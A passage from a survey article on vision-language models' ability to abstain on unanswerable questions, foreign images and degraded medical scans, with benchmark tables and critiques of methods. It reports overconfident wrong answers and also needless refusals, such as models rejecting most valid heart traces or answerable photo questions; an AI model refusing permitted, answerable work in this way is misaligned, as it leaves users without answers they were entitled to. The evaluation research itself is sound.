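| Model | Correct option missing | All options unsuitable | Image mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 2B | 6.8% | 14.6% | 15.4% |
| InternVL2 8B | 28.5% | 30.1% | 28.4% |
| InternVL2 40B | 43.5% | 45.0% | 42.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 17.8% | 27.0% | 33.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 50.5% | 48.9% | 55.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 22.2% | 17.8% | 9.6% |
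| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 4.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 11.5% | 19.7% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 32.2% | 46.1% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 56.1% | 65.2% |

Dual accuracy rises with size in the InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT families and between the two Qwen generations, but it falls with size in the LLaVA-OneVision models. The 7B LLaVA-OneVision model is much better than the 0.5B model at ordinary questions, but it almost never rejects an unsolvable one. Size therefore helps only if the training doesn't teach the model to answer everything. Across all the models tested, accuracy on ordinary questions correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy on unsolvable ones, with coefficients between 0.07 and 0.42 depending on the test and the prompt.

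Most models improved, some only slightly, when the prompt mentioned that a question might be unsolvable. With explicit instructions, InternVL2 40B rose from 43.5% to 67.9% on questions with a missing option and GPT-4o rose from 45.6% to 59.3%, but LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B fell from 22.2% to 0.1%.

LLaVA-NeXT 34B's score on questions whose correct option was missing fell from 50.5% to 29.9% when the prompt added "None of the above", even though that was the right answer. The prompt with the added option also told the model to reply with only a letter, which may have hurt its score more than the extra option helped. This would fit the effect of label-only prompts on Qwen 2, but the benchmark made both changes at once, so their effects can't be separated.

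The team also tested whether the failures came from misreading images or from the language model. They put the correct answer into the prompt, for example by stating that there were three cows, and then offered "two", "four", "eight" and "None of the above". A model can solve this without seeing the image. GPT-4o succeeded on most types of question, so its remaining errors probably came from misreading images. LLaVA-NeXT 13B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and Qwen2-VL did very badly, so much of their problem lies in the language model.

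As this diagnosis predicts, step-by-step written reasoning raised LLaVA-OneVision 7B's score on the missing-option test from 4.5% to 37.9%, although its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 85.4% to 77.1%. GPT-4o gained only two points on the missing-option test and lost about eight on each of the other two tests.

### What the text gives away

He and Chen object that the text of MM-UPD's questions gives away which ones are unsolvable. They fed the questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the images and recorded the model's internal activations just before it would have replied. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, on those activations to predict which questions were unsolvable. On the missing-option test, the probe was right 99.8% of the time, whereas always guessing "solvable" would have scored 57%.

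The likely cause is that deleting the correct option leaves a four-option question with only three. In real questions, the number of options is unrelated to whether the question has an answer.

The probe was also right 98.1% of the time on questions with unsuitable options, but the objection is weaker here because the test is meant to measure the ability to detect that the options don't fit. The text alone shows that "father and daughter" doesn't answer a question about the weather, so a high score on this part requires little or no vision.

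On the mismatched images, the text-only probe was right 50.0% of the time. This is chance level, as expected, since each question appears with both a suitable and an unsuitable image. A probe that received only the image scored 74.7%. He and Chen attribute this to the random pairing of images from different sources, which left the mismatched images statistically different from the others.

These results prove that shortcuts exist, but not that the tested models used them. The probe learned from thousands of labelled examples which features went with "unsolvable", whereas a VLM in the base setting gets one question at a time and no labels. Having only three options is a clue only if the model has learned that the original question had four.

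The scores also suggest that models did not rely heavily on the option count, since doing so should have produced much better results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model whose activations gave the probe its near-perfect accuracy, had a dual accuracy of only 32.2% on missing options, and several other open models scored below 2%. The shortcut may still have raised some scores slightly. One could check by replacing the deleted answer with an additional wrong one, so that both versions list four options.

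The leak is a more serious problem for training. Fine-tuning a model on questions like these could teach it to count options, which would raise its score without improving its judgement of images. He and Chen are right to want a cleaner dataset for training, and they filtered their own benchmark, VAD-R, to remove such cues.

They also list MM-UPD among the benchmarks that hint at abstention. This is true of its option and instruction settings but not its base setting, so the low scores there are evidence about spontaneous abstention. Wang and Nalisnick's test can't measure spontaneous abstention because it always offers "unknown". But its prompt is the same for all 3,000 photographs, so the text can't reveal which ones are anomalous.

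### Two hundred labels

Much of the older research on out-of-distribution detection used CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) describes the basic method, which compares the image with a text prompt for every listed class. If even the highest similarity is low, the image probably belongs to none of the classes. Later methods add negative prompts, such as "none of the above" descriptions, to match images outside the listed classes. The performance of these methods is limited by how well the negative prompts are chosen.

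*Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes a system that uses several rounds of dialogue with a VLM to suggest what images that fit none of the labels might look like. The VLM helps a detector here, and the research doesn't directly test whether the VLM would abstain by itself.

In *Reflexive Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024) gave VLMs the standard test. Their main experiment used 200 ImageNet classes. They listed all 200 in the prompt, added "none of these classes" and asked the model for a confidence score for each. The images outside these classes came from five datasets, two "near" (similar to the listed classes) and three "far". They measured performance by AUROC, using the highest confidence the model gave to any listed class.

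GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 88.5% over all the foreign images, Gemini 1.5 Pro 85.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73.7%. A version of CLIP, which does not generate text, scored 83.5%, so models that generate text did not always do better. Near images were harder than far ones. GPT-4o scored 92% and 81% on the two near datasets, compared with 96% to 98% on the three far ones. In one case, InternVL2-26B labelled a spider "spider web" with almost complete confidence.

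These models date from 2024, so the numbers are a poor guide to what current models can do. The effect of similarity is more likely to last. Ten broad labels such as "bird" and "truck" describe very different things. When there are 200 specific labels, an image that fits none of them often closely resembles what one of them describes, so rejecting them all requires a finer judgement.

On a smaller sample, Kim and colleagues counted how many foreign images each model rejected outright. InternVL2-26B rejected 27%, InternVL2-76B 56% and GPT-4o 84%. They then tried a two-stage prompt. The model first suggests 20 visually similar classes and 20 dissimilar ones, and the second stage adds these to the original 200. The rejection rates, which now included images assigned to a suggested class, rose to 89%, 91% and 96%. For instance, a doughnut that a model had labelled a "bagel" was now labelled a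 "chocolate dipped donut".

InternVL2-26B's AUROC rose only from 63% to 66% when GPT-4o suggested extra classes from the list of labels alone, but it rose to 93% when the suggestions were based on each image. This suggests that InternVL2-26B could often recognise the foreign object but needed a specific name to choose. It chose "none of these classes" far too rarely, although that option was always available. Kim and colleagues suggest that training on matching pairs of images and text, or later training on human preferences, may have made models less likely to answer outside the prompt's categories.

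When an early version of Kim and colleagues' prompt listed only the 200 classes, some models often responded to an image from outside those classes by correctly naming the object or declining to choose. Kim and colleagues treated this as unintended behaviour and added the rejection class to keep replies within the listed options. For a user, though, the object's true name would usually have been the most helpful reply.

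The scoring may also have excluded some reasonable refusals. Kim and colleagues measured performance only on replies in the required format, which excluded about 15% of GPT-4o's replies and 20% of Claude's. For most of the commercial models, the most common error was failing to identify the image, and they suggest that these models often decline to answer when they are unsure.

Researchers often set a detector's confidence threshold so that it accepts 95% of the valid images, then measure how many foreign images it also accepts. InternVL2-76B accepted 100% of the foreign images in one sample and 44% in a smaller one. Most of its confidence scores were 0 or 100. If slightly more than 5% of the valid images score 0, the threshold has to drop to 0, which lets in every foreign image. With scores like these, the label the model chooses is more informative than any threshold on its confidence.

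Miyai and colleagues propose applying methods from this field to unsolvable questions. For example, one could use the perplexity of a model's reply, which measures how improbable its words were according to the model's own probabilities, and treat a high value as a warning. This would give a graded score even for a model whose stated confidence is always 0 or 100.

### Defects in familiar objects

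In factory inspection, an anomaly is a defect in a familiar product, such as a scratch on a bottle or a missing screw. The usual options are "normal" and "defective", and one of them is correct. A model that answers "unknown" for a clear photograph of a cracked bottle has missed the defect, although the same answer would be right for a photograph of a volcano if the only labels offered were the ten from CIFAR-10.

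The two tasks also depend on different evidence. To reject a foreign image, a model has to recognise the main subject and compare it with a list. To find a defect, it has to know how the particular product should look and notice a departure that may cover only a tiny part of the picture. A model could do the first perfectly and still fail at the second, so Qwen 2.5 72B's 98.6% recall on foreign photographs does not imply that it would be any good at inspection.

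Lin and colleagues' OODBench includes a related case, in which objects appear in a distorted or unusual form but still belong to their usual category. The ten VLMs they tested did notably worse on the benchmark's roughly 40,000 yes-or-no questions than on ordinary examples.

If an inspection camera is out of focus, the model may be unable to tell whether a mark is a scratch or a reflection, and it should abstain and ask for another photograph. It should also abstain if the wrong product comes down the line, because neither "normal" nor "defective" is a useful label. An inspection test that contains only sound and damaged examples of the right product doesn't measure whether a model abstains in these cases. It would also need blurred photographs and foreign objects, with separate scores for missed defects, false alarms and refusals.

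## Electrocardiograms, galaxies and medical scans

VLMs can tell a cat from a truck, but when Wang and Nalisnick also tested their six models on heart traces and galaxies, abstention worked much less well. They concluded that a model probably needs to understand a domain well before it can recognise uncertainty in it. If so, a hospital could not get reliable abstention just by adding an instruction to a general model's prompt.

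This claim conflates recognizing that you can't read an image with recognizing which images are ambiguous. People who have never studied cardiology can admit that they can't read a heart trace, but telling clear-cut traces from borderline ones takes training. A model without that knowledge should therefore find it hard to sort clear cases from doubtful ones, but it could still abstain on all of them.

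### Heart traces and random lines

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line with a repeating pattern of waves. Wang and Nalisnick used images of 500 normal traces, 500 abnormal traces and 500 anomalies. They made each anomaly by joining 128 random points with lines. The models had to label each image "normal" or "abnormal", or return "unknown" if it did not look like an ECG or fitted neither category. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

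| Model | Precision | Recall | Line drawings rejected (of 500) | Real traces rejected (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 69.8% | 30.8% | 154 | about 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 99.8% | 99.4% | 497 | about 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.8% | 100% | 500 | about 336 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.7% | 97.2% | 486 | about 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.8% | 100% | 500 | about 756 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.0% | 100% | 500 | about 889 |

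GPT-4o-mini caught every anomaly but also rejected almost nine in ten real traces. Its F1 was 53%, compared with 50% for rejecting all 1,500 images. Wang and Nalisnick credit the Qwen models with remarkable precision and recall, but this is true only of the two 7B models.

Larger models did not consistently do better. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, needless rejections fell from 336 with the 3B model to 50 with the 7B model, then rose to 756 with the 72B model. The older Qwen 2 7B did best, although it had been the second-weakest model at rejecting photographs that fitted none of the CIFAR-10 labels.

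Five of the six models caught at least 97% of the drawings, but telling a scribble from an ECG takes little knowledge of cardiology. The models differed more in how they handled the real traces, where the scoring is debatable. The prompt allowed "unknown" for any signal that "cannot be classified into either of the categories". A model that recognises an ECG but can't tell whether it is normal could therefore reasonably answer "unknown", yet every such answer lowers its precision. GPT-4o-mini's 889 rejections may mean only that it couldn't tell whether those traces were normal.

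Qwen 2 7B's near-perfect score also doesn't show that it can read an ECG. The published results cover only the rejections, so a model that called every real trace "normal" would get the same score. It would help to know how often GPT-4o-mini was right on the 111 or so traces it labeled, and how often it would have been right on the other 889 if it had been forced to choose. If its forced answers were right only half the time, they would be no better than guesses, and rejecting those traces would have lost no useful answers.

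### Galaxies that volunteers disagree about

In the Galaxy Zoo project, volunteers classify photographs of galaxies by answering questions about their shape. Each image has an agreement score, which is the share of volunteers who chose the most popular category. Wang and Nalisnick divided 5,000 images into three groups, with agreement above 75%, from 50 to 75%, and below 50%.

The models had to choose one of four categories: smooth and round, smooth and cigar-shaped, a disk seen edge-on, and a spiral without a central bar. The prompt described each category and, in the rejection condition, allowed the answer "unknown" for very ambiguous images.

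Accuracy fell significantly as the volunteers disagreed more, and the rejection prompt improved it only marginally. The same prompt had brought large gains on noisy photographs of everyday objects. Wang and Nalisnick also sampled several answers per image to estimate the models' confidence. As disagreement rose, this confidence stayed about the same, and the models' captions did not become more varied.

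The fall in accuracy is not very informative in itself, because the "correct" label is the volunteers' most popular answer. On the most disputed images, fewer than half of the volunteers chose it, so a randomly selected volunteer would be "wrong" more than half the time. The failure of the rejection prompt is more informative, since a model that could recognize the disputed galaxies should have avoided many of these errors by declining to answer.

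However, an image with a low agreement score may not be ambiguous among the four listed categories, because the volunteers could also choose others, such as a barred spiral. Suppose 45% of them called a galaxy an unbarred spiral and 40% called it a barred one. Its score would fall in the highest level of disagreement, but the prompt lists only the unbarred spiral, and a model could defensibly choose it. Counting only the votes for the four listed categories would give a better measure of when to abstain.

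### Missing knowledge or a confusing prompt

Wang and Nalisnick attribute the galaxy result to missing knowledge, citing research in which a general-purpose version of CLIP was much worse at classifying galaxies than a version trained on them. General models therefore probably know little about galaxy shapes, but the research doesn't show that this is why they failed to abstain.

The prompt may have been at fault. It required the model to classify each galaxy into "exactly one of the four categories", but the next sentence allowed the answer "unknown". A model that gave more weight to the stricter instruction would rarely abstain, regardless of its knowledge of astronomy.

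The experiment on damaged photographs counts against this explanation. Its prompt also presupposed that one of the labels was right before allowing "unknown", yet the models abstained on many noisy images. The flat caption diversity also counts against it, because the caption prompt did not ask for a category.

The two classification prompts differed, though. The galaxy prompt used the more emphatic "exactly one" and told the model that it was an expert astronomer, which might discourage it from expressing uncertainty. Nobody has reported running the galaxy test without these phrases, which would be an easy way to measure their effect.

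The type of ambiguity may also matter. Anyone can see heavy noise, even if they can't identify the object underneath. A disputed galaxy may look as clear as an undisputed one, because the doubt is about whether a faint feature counts as a spiral arm. The models may have learned to associate "ambiguous" with poor image quality. Adding noise to clear galaxy images would test this. If the models then abstained, it would show that they can recognise bad images in an unfamiliar domain but not difficult cases.

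Missing knowledge is the more likely explanation for the galaxies, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A stronger test would teach a model about galaxy shapes without giving it any examples of abstention, then check whether it abstained on the right images. *Radio Astronomy in the Era of Vision-Language Models* includes some of what such a test would need. It gave general VLMs written prompts, schematic diagrams and example images to help them sort radio galaxies into two classes.

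### Uncertainty across types of scan

Medical images allow a broader test because a single model can be good at one type of scan and poor at another. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty in 12 VLMs, using 1,680 multiple-choice questions, 210 for each of eight types of image.

Some of the eight methods use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. Others measure how much the model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. One of the simplest methods, which uses the probability of the chosen option's letter, was usually the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. It reached an AUROC of 72% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model.

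For this model, the quality of the uncertainty estimates closely followed its accuracy. The estimates were best on MRI scans, where the model answered 69% of questions correctly, and worst on endoscopy and histopathology (tissue under a microscope), where it answered 34% and 32% correctly. On those last two types, no method had an AUROC above about 60%. The difference between MRI and histopathology was larger than the overall difference between the best and worst methods.

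This supports Wang and Nalisnick's claim, but part of the pattern may come from guessing. If a model gets only a third of multiple-choice questions right, many of its correct answers are probably lucky guesses, and no measure of uncertainty can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

But guessing doesn't explain Qwen2.5-VL-72B's overconfidence. On these two types of image, its confidence and accuracy differed by about 40 percentage points on average. With accuracy around a third, this implies an average confidence of roughly 70%. The model's confidence was too high overall, and it also didn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

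The relationship between accuracy and uncertainty did not hold for Molmo-7B. The letter-probability method tended to work worse on the types of scan where that model was more accurate. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) reports that larger VLMs consistently estimate their uncertainty better, but none of the model families in Fazla and colleagues' study improved steadily with size in both AUROC and calibration.

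Medical training did not help much either. The two versions of MedGemma, Google's medical VLM, were less accurate than general Qwen2.5 models of similar size and had the worst calibration overall. These results count against the claim that domain knowledge improves judgement of uncertainty, if "domain knowledge" means training on medical data. The claim is better supported if the term means answering the questions correctly.

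### Hiding the right diagnosis

Fazla and colleagues then made two new versions of each question. One added the option "None of the options is correct" and kept the right answer. The other replaced the right answer with this option, which therefore became correct. The table gives accuracy for some of the models, with the last two columns calculated from the published changes.

| Model | Original question | "None" added | "None" replaces the right answer |
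|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.1% | 41.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 40.2% | 31.4% |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 35.6% | 6.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 37.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.0% | 36.5% | 30.7% |

The last column is in effect abstention recall, since the only correct answer is "none". Even the best model picked a wrong diagnosis more than two-thirds of the time. Uncertainty estimates rarely rose enough to reflect these errors, and for some combinations of model and method they fell.

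Detecting that the right answer is missing takes considerable knowledge of it, so models that failed most of the original questions can be expected to score low. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B also switched to a wrong option on about 60% of the questions it had first answered correctly. Although some of those first answers were presumably lucky guesses, a figure this large suggests that a model can recognise a correct diagnosis in a list and still choose a wrong one when the correct one is removed.

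Uncertainty on the original question partly predicted these switches. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the letter-probability method predicted which correct answers would change with an AUROC of 65% when the right option was missing, and 80% when "none" was only an extra option. Fazla and colleagues consider this useful for finding fragile answers but not reliable enough to act on in individual cases.

### Degraded scans

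Noise, patient movement and faulty equipment also degrade scans. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on almost 25,000 questions about scans with 18 kinds of simulated damage. Accuracy fell as the damage increased, but the models remained overconfident. Liu and colleagues call this an "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves.

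Their definition of the effect is broad, requiring only that accuracy falls and the gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't shrink. If a model's accuracy dropped from 70% to 50% and its confidence from 90% to 75%, the gap would widen from 20 to 25 points and the model would qualify, even though its confidence had clearly responded to the damage. Confidence here means agreement between repeated answers, so a model that gives the same default answer every time looks certain.

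The benchmark doesn't show when models should have abstained. Three radiologists set the levels of image damage so that diagnosis remained possible even at the worst one, and the team removed images that had lost the features needed for diagnosis. So a competent reader would still answer these questions, perhaps with less confidence.

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, did give MedGemma the option to abstain. They selected images it had classified correctly and confidently, then added noise or blur in steps. At some step, the share of confident correct answers fell to what a model could achieve by always giving the same answer. The table shows how often MedGemma abstained at that step.

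| Images | With noise | With blur |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 35% | 84% |
| Skin lesions | 0% | 0% |
| Radiology scans | 16% | 13% |

MedGemma had classified all these images correctly when they were clean, so a simple lack of knowledge can't explain why it abstained on blurred retinas but never on blurred skin. When the images were completely black, it abstained on all 256 "retinas" but diagnosed all 346 "skin lesions" as actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage), the first option in the list.

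Even MedGemma's abstentions on black retinal images depended on the position of the abstention option in the prompt. The option was originally last in the list. When Hao and Floresca moved it to the beginning or the middle, MedGemma stopped abstaining on these images altogether. Testing only the original order would have made MedGemma appear able to recognize when no retina was visible.

Another model in the study, the general-purpose Ovis, abstained on all 2,930 clean retinal photographs and on none of the 10,015 skin images, for which it apparently always chose the letter A. GPT-4o-mini's rejection of 889 heart traces should therefore be interpreted with caution. It may have abstained because it couldn't interpret the traces, but the way a prompt is written can also lead a model to answer "unknown" for a whole dataset.

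Medical training doesn't reliably help models recognise a degraded scan either, although this is simpler than reading one. *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025) tested 23 models on judging the quality of medical images, and several specialised medical models did worse than general ones.

*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested four medical VLMs on chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal images. It used damaged images, garbled questions, and images that did not match their questions. Performance dropped sharply, and uncertainty estimates based on the spread of a model's answers were only weakly related to whether they were correct.

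The study proposes that a model ask for clarification when the input is corrupted and abstain when the case itself is uncertain. This is sensible in a clinic, where a technician needs to retake a blurred X-ray and a radiologist needs to read a difficult one.

### The wrong organ or the wrong kind of scan

Before reading a scan, a radiologist checks that it shows the right part of the body, from the right angle and with the right technique. VLMs sometimes fail at this check. In an expert review of medical models' errors, *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists misidentifying the type of image, such as mistaking a pathology slide for a clinical photograph, as one of four main kinds.

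*MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) has 1,880 tasks built around such checks. Each task shows a grid of four or nine images, and the model has to find the one that doesn't belong, if there is one, such as an abdominal scan among chest scans or an image that is upside down. In 705 tasks, all the images belong together and the right answer is that nothing is wrong. The table shows accuracy on each type of task for some of the 17 models and a human expert.

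| Reader | One image is wrong | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 89.4% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.1% | 60.9% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 44.6% | 64.1% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.1% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 73.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.9% | 2.9% |

Most of these models reported a fault in most of the normal grids. Qwen3-VL-8B did so almost every time, and its predecessor did so much less often. The question format also made a large difference. When asked to locate the wrong image, MedGemma was right 86.1% of the time when it answered freely but only 23.6% of the time when it had to pick from a list.

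Khan and colleagues treat the correct "nothing is wrong" answers as a sign that models can learn to abstain, but that answer is a judgement about the images, not an abstention. The prompt also tells the model to look for an inconsistency, which may encourage false alarms. In ordinary use, a clinician would upload a scan and ask about a disease without mentioning that the scan might be the wrong one, and the model would have to notice the mistake by itself.

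In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs 1,852 yes-or-no questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, then repeated the questions with a photograph of a cat in place of every X-ray. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 1,599 times (86%), usually explaining that there was no chest in the picture. When random noise replaced the X-rays, it declined only 840 times (45%).

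LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to the questions when given an X-ray, noise or the cat. When MedGemma 1.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B answered, they always said "no". A doctor who saw only that answer would think the patient's X-ray was clear, although "no" is literally correct for a photograph of a cat, which shows no fluid around a patient's lungs. The general-purpose Gemma was therefore much safer here than either medical model, and it only had to recognise that the cat photograph did not show a chest.

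A subtler error is to upload another patient's X-ray. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced an X-ray with one that called for the opposite answer, the three VLMs that made real use of the image changed only 48 to 54% of their correct answers. The models could not have detected the swap, because the new image was a genuine chest X-ray and the question gave no details about the patient. But the result shows that many of their correct answers had depended little on the image.

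A written medical history could help a model notice such a mix-up if the history and the scan disagree, but models tend to rely on the text. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced patients' X-rays while keeping their histories, and most models' accuracy barely changed. MedGemma's fell from 76% to 72%. A model that gets most of its answer from the history is unlikely to notice that the scan contradicts it.

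Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a more direct test of whether models refuse in such cases. Their benchmark, *MedVIGIL*, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions based on 300 cases supervised by clinicians. In some questions the image no longer supports the premise, or the question refers to the wrong region or the wrong side of the body. Radiologists wrote both the refusal options and the correct answers, so the benchmark can distinguish a justified refusal from a failure to read a valid scan.

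## Questions the image cannot answer

MedVIGIL's questions include a refusal option, so a model can abstain by choosing a letter. *Dr. No* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the multiple-choice version of the UNK-VQA benchmark. UNK-VQA contains questions and images altered, for example by replacing a noun, so that the picture no longer supports an answer. A model succeeds on an altered question only if it selects "Unanswerable".

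Spontaneous abstention is harder, because the model has to detect that evidence is missing while trying to answer, then decline a question that seems to presuppose an answer. Measuring the difference requires asking the same questions with and without mentioning answerability, as He and Chen did with VAD-R (Visual Answerability Diagnosis with Rationales).

### Photographs with missing evidence

Many earlier benchmarks create unanswerable questions by editing images, and the edits can reveal which questions are unanswerable. TUBench, for example, blanks out cells in tables. A classifier that He and Chen trained on the images alone separated TUBench's answerable table questions from its unanswerable ones with 99.7% accuracy.

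VAD-R uses unedited photographs from DOCCI, a collection of images with detailed descriptions. The unanswerable questions are about things the photographs don't show. One question is what number appears on a distant, out-of-focus billboard. Another is how many objects are reflected in a car, where the reflection is too indistinct to count them.

A large Qwen model wrote the questions, and 30,386 remained after a first quality check. He and Chen then trained a classifier to predict from the text alone whether a question was answerable, and kept the 8,357 questions on which it did worst. Of these, 4,066 were supposed to be unanswerable. A second Qwen model compared those with the photographs and confirmed that 926 were. He and Chen added 926 answerable questions and set aside 300 for testing, half of them answerable. On these 300, classifiers that received only the text or only the image were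 right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

The table shows why the 926 questions have no answer. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels.

| Missing evidence | Share of unanswerable questions |
|---|---|
| Detail too small or resolution too low | 52.4% |
| Object blocked from view or not visible | 44.3% |
| Object cut off by the edge of the photograph | 11.4% |
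| Text unreadable | 11.1% |
| Object absent from the scene | 9.5% |
| Answer requires outside knowledge | 1.7% |

### Answering and judging

In the first condition, the prompt contains only the question, and another Qwen model classifies the reply as an answer or an abstention. In the second, the prompt asks for a yes or no on whether "a viewer" could "reliably answer the question" from the image, and the model doesn't answer the question itself.

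The first column of figures below is abstention recall in the first condition. The other two come from the second condition.

| Model | Abstained when answering | Judged unanswerable, correctly | Judged answerable, correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
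| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Average of eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Average of three closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 68.4% |

GPT-5.4-mini is the clearest case. When asked whether the image could answer a question, it was right about nine times in ten, for answerable and unanswerable questions alike. Without that prompt, it declined to answer only about one in eight of the unanswerable ones. It could usually tell that the evidence was missing, so poor visual perception can't be the main reason it answered. The models' internal activations also differed between the two kinds of question, even when the models were answering directly.

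For other models, recall rises partly because they are more likely to judge any question unanswerable. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified almost every unanswerable question, but it accepted only 38.4% of the answerable ones, compared with the 96.7% it attempted when answering directly. A product that answered only the questions the model accepted would reject most of those that could be answered from the photograph.

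A fairer summary of the two conditions is the share of all questions on which a model correctly chose whether to answer or abstain. This rose from 55.7% to 77.6% for the open models and from 57.2% to 81.7% for the closed ones. A model that always answers would score 50%. The improvement is substantial, but much smaller than the rise in recall suggests.

Counting was the weakest skill. When answering directly, every model abstained on fewer than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions. GPT-5.4-mini abstained on only 1.6%, though it judged all of those questions unanswerable when asked whether they were answerable. On questions about the location of objects, the four Qwen models abstained about two-thirds of the time or more. The difference is probably because a small number is always a plausible answer to "how many", much as the listed options were plausible answers in Vohra and Xu's multiple-choice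 test. Counting makes up 42% of the test questions, so it lowers the overall figures. If the four skills had equal weight, Qwen3.6-27B's recall would be 31.6%.

With 150 unanswerable test questions, a recall near 20% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the test can't show whether Qwen3.6-27B or the newer Qwen3.8-27B is better. The older and much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B seems worse than both, though all three answered more than three-quarters of the questions they should have declined.

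Qwen models also wrote the questions, checked them and judged the replies, so the test partly reflects what Qwen models classify as unanswerable. A human expert who audited 100 test questions found 93 correctly labelled, six wrong and one borderline. The audit is reassuring, but the checking model had confirmed fewer than a quarter of the candidate questions meant to be unanswerable, which suggests that it is often hard to tell whether a question can be answered. The three closed models are also their makers' smaller, cheaper models.

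### The same difference in flagship models

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested larger closed models with 1,404 pairs built from simulated physics videos. In half of the pairs, one video shows how a scene ends and the other hides the outcome behind a wall or stops early, for example while dice are still tumbling. In the other half, the video stays the same but one question is unanswerable, for instance because it mentions a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

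The standard prompt doesn't mention abstention, while the guided prompt tells the model to reply "I don't know" if the evidence is insufficient. Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention recall rose from 30% under the standard prompt to 83% under the guided one, and GPT-5 Pro's rose from 18% to 64%. Needless refusals rose only from 1.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.7% to 1.7% for GPT-5 Pro, and both models' accuracy on answerable questions barely changed.

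That is a much smaller loss than Claude Haiku 4.5 had on VAD-R. The models and questions differ, but the prompts may also matter. Pramono and colleagues still asked for an answer but let the model decline. The prompt from He and Chen asked whether "a viewer" could answer reliably, which a cautious model could interpret as requiring near certainty.

The standard scores also overstate how well the models recognize missing visual evidence, because half of the unanswerable cases instead have a contradiction in the question's wording, which is evidently easier to catch. When the video stopped before the outcome, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained only 6.5% of the time, but it abstained on 54.6% of the impossible questions about the same kinds of scene. For GPT-5 Pro, the figures were 0.4% and 23.8%.

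Permission to abstain doesn't always have much effect. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered science and engineering questions by masking, cropping or contradicting the evidence. Their standard prompt allowed models to abstain but didn't press them to. A stronger prompt warned them about the consequences of wrong answers. In another run, the standard prompt also asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

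| Model | Standard prompt | With a confidence rating | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 39.0% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0% | 8.3% | 18.2% |

These figures measure abstention recall. Asking GPT-5 to rate its confidence affected recall as much as warning it about errors. Asking for a confidence rating can therefore change whether the model answers at all, so it isn't a neutral way to measure uncertainty.

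### Requests that are only partly answerable

A user may ask for several things at once when the image can support all but one. Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Knowing What Not to Answer*, built a benchmark called KoNA around such requests. In one example, the user asks for the shape of a small spice jar and the brand name on its label. The shape is visible but the name is too far away to read, so a good reply describes the shape and declines to name the brand.

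KoNA has 3,100 images, 1,500 of them for testing. Each image comes with a single question that calls for a refusal or correction, a compound question that adds an answerable part to it, and a fully answerable question. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions, and human workers checked the test set. The default prompt gives no advice about refusing.

Two of the five categories concern missing visual evidence. "Visual inaccessibility" covers details that can't be seen because of blur, lighting, angle or an obstruction. "Universal unknown" covers things a picture can suggest but not establish, such as how two people are related. The table gives the share of acceptable replies.

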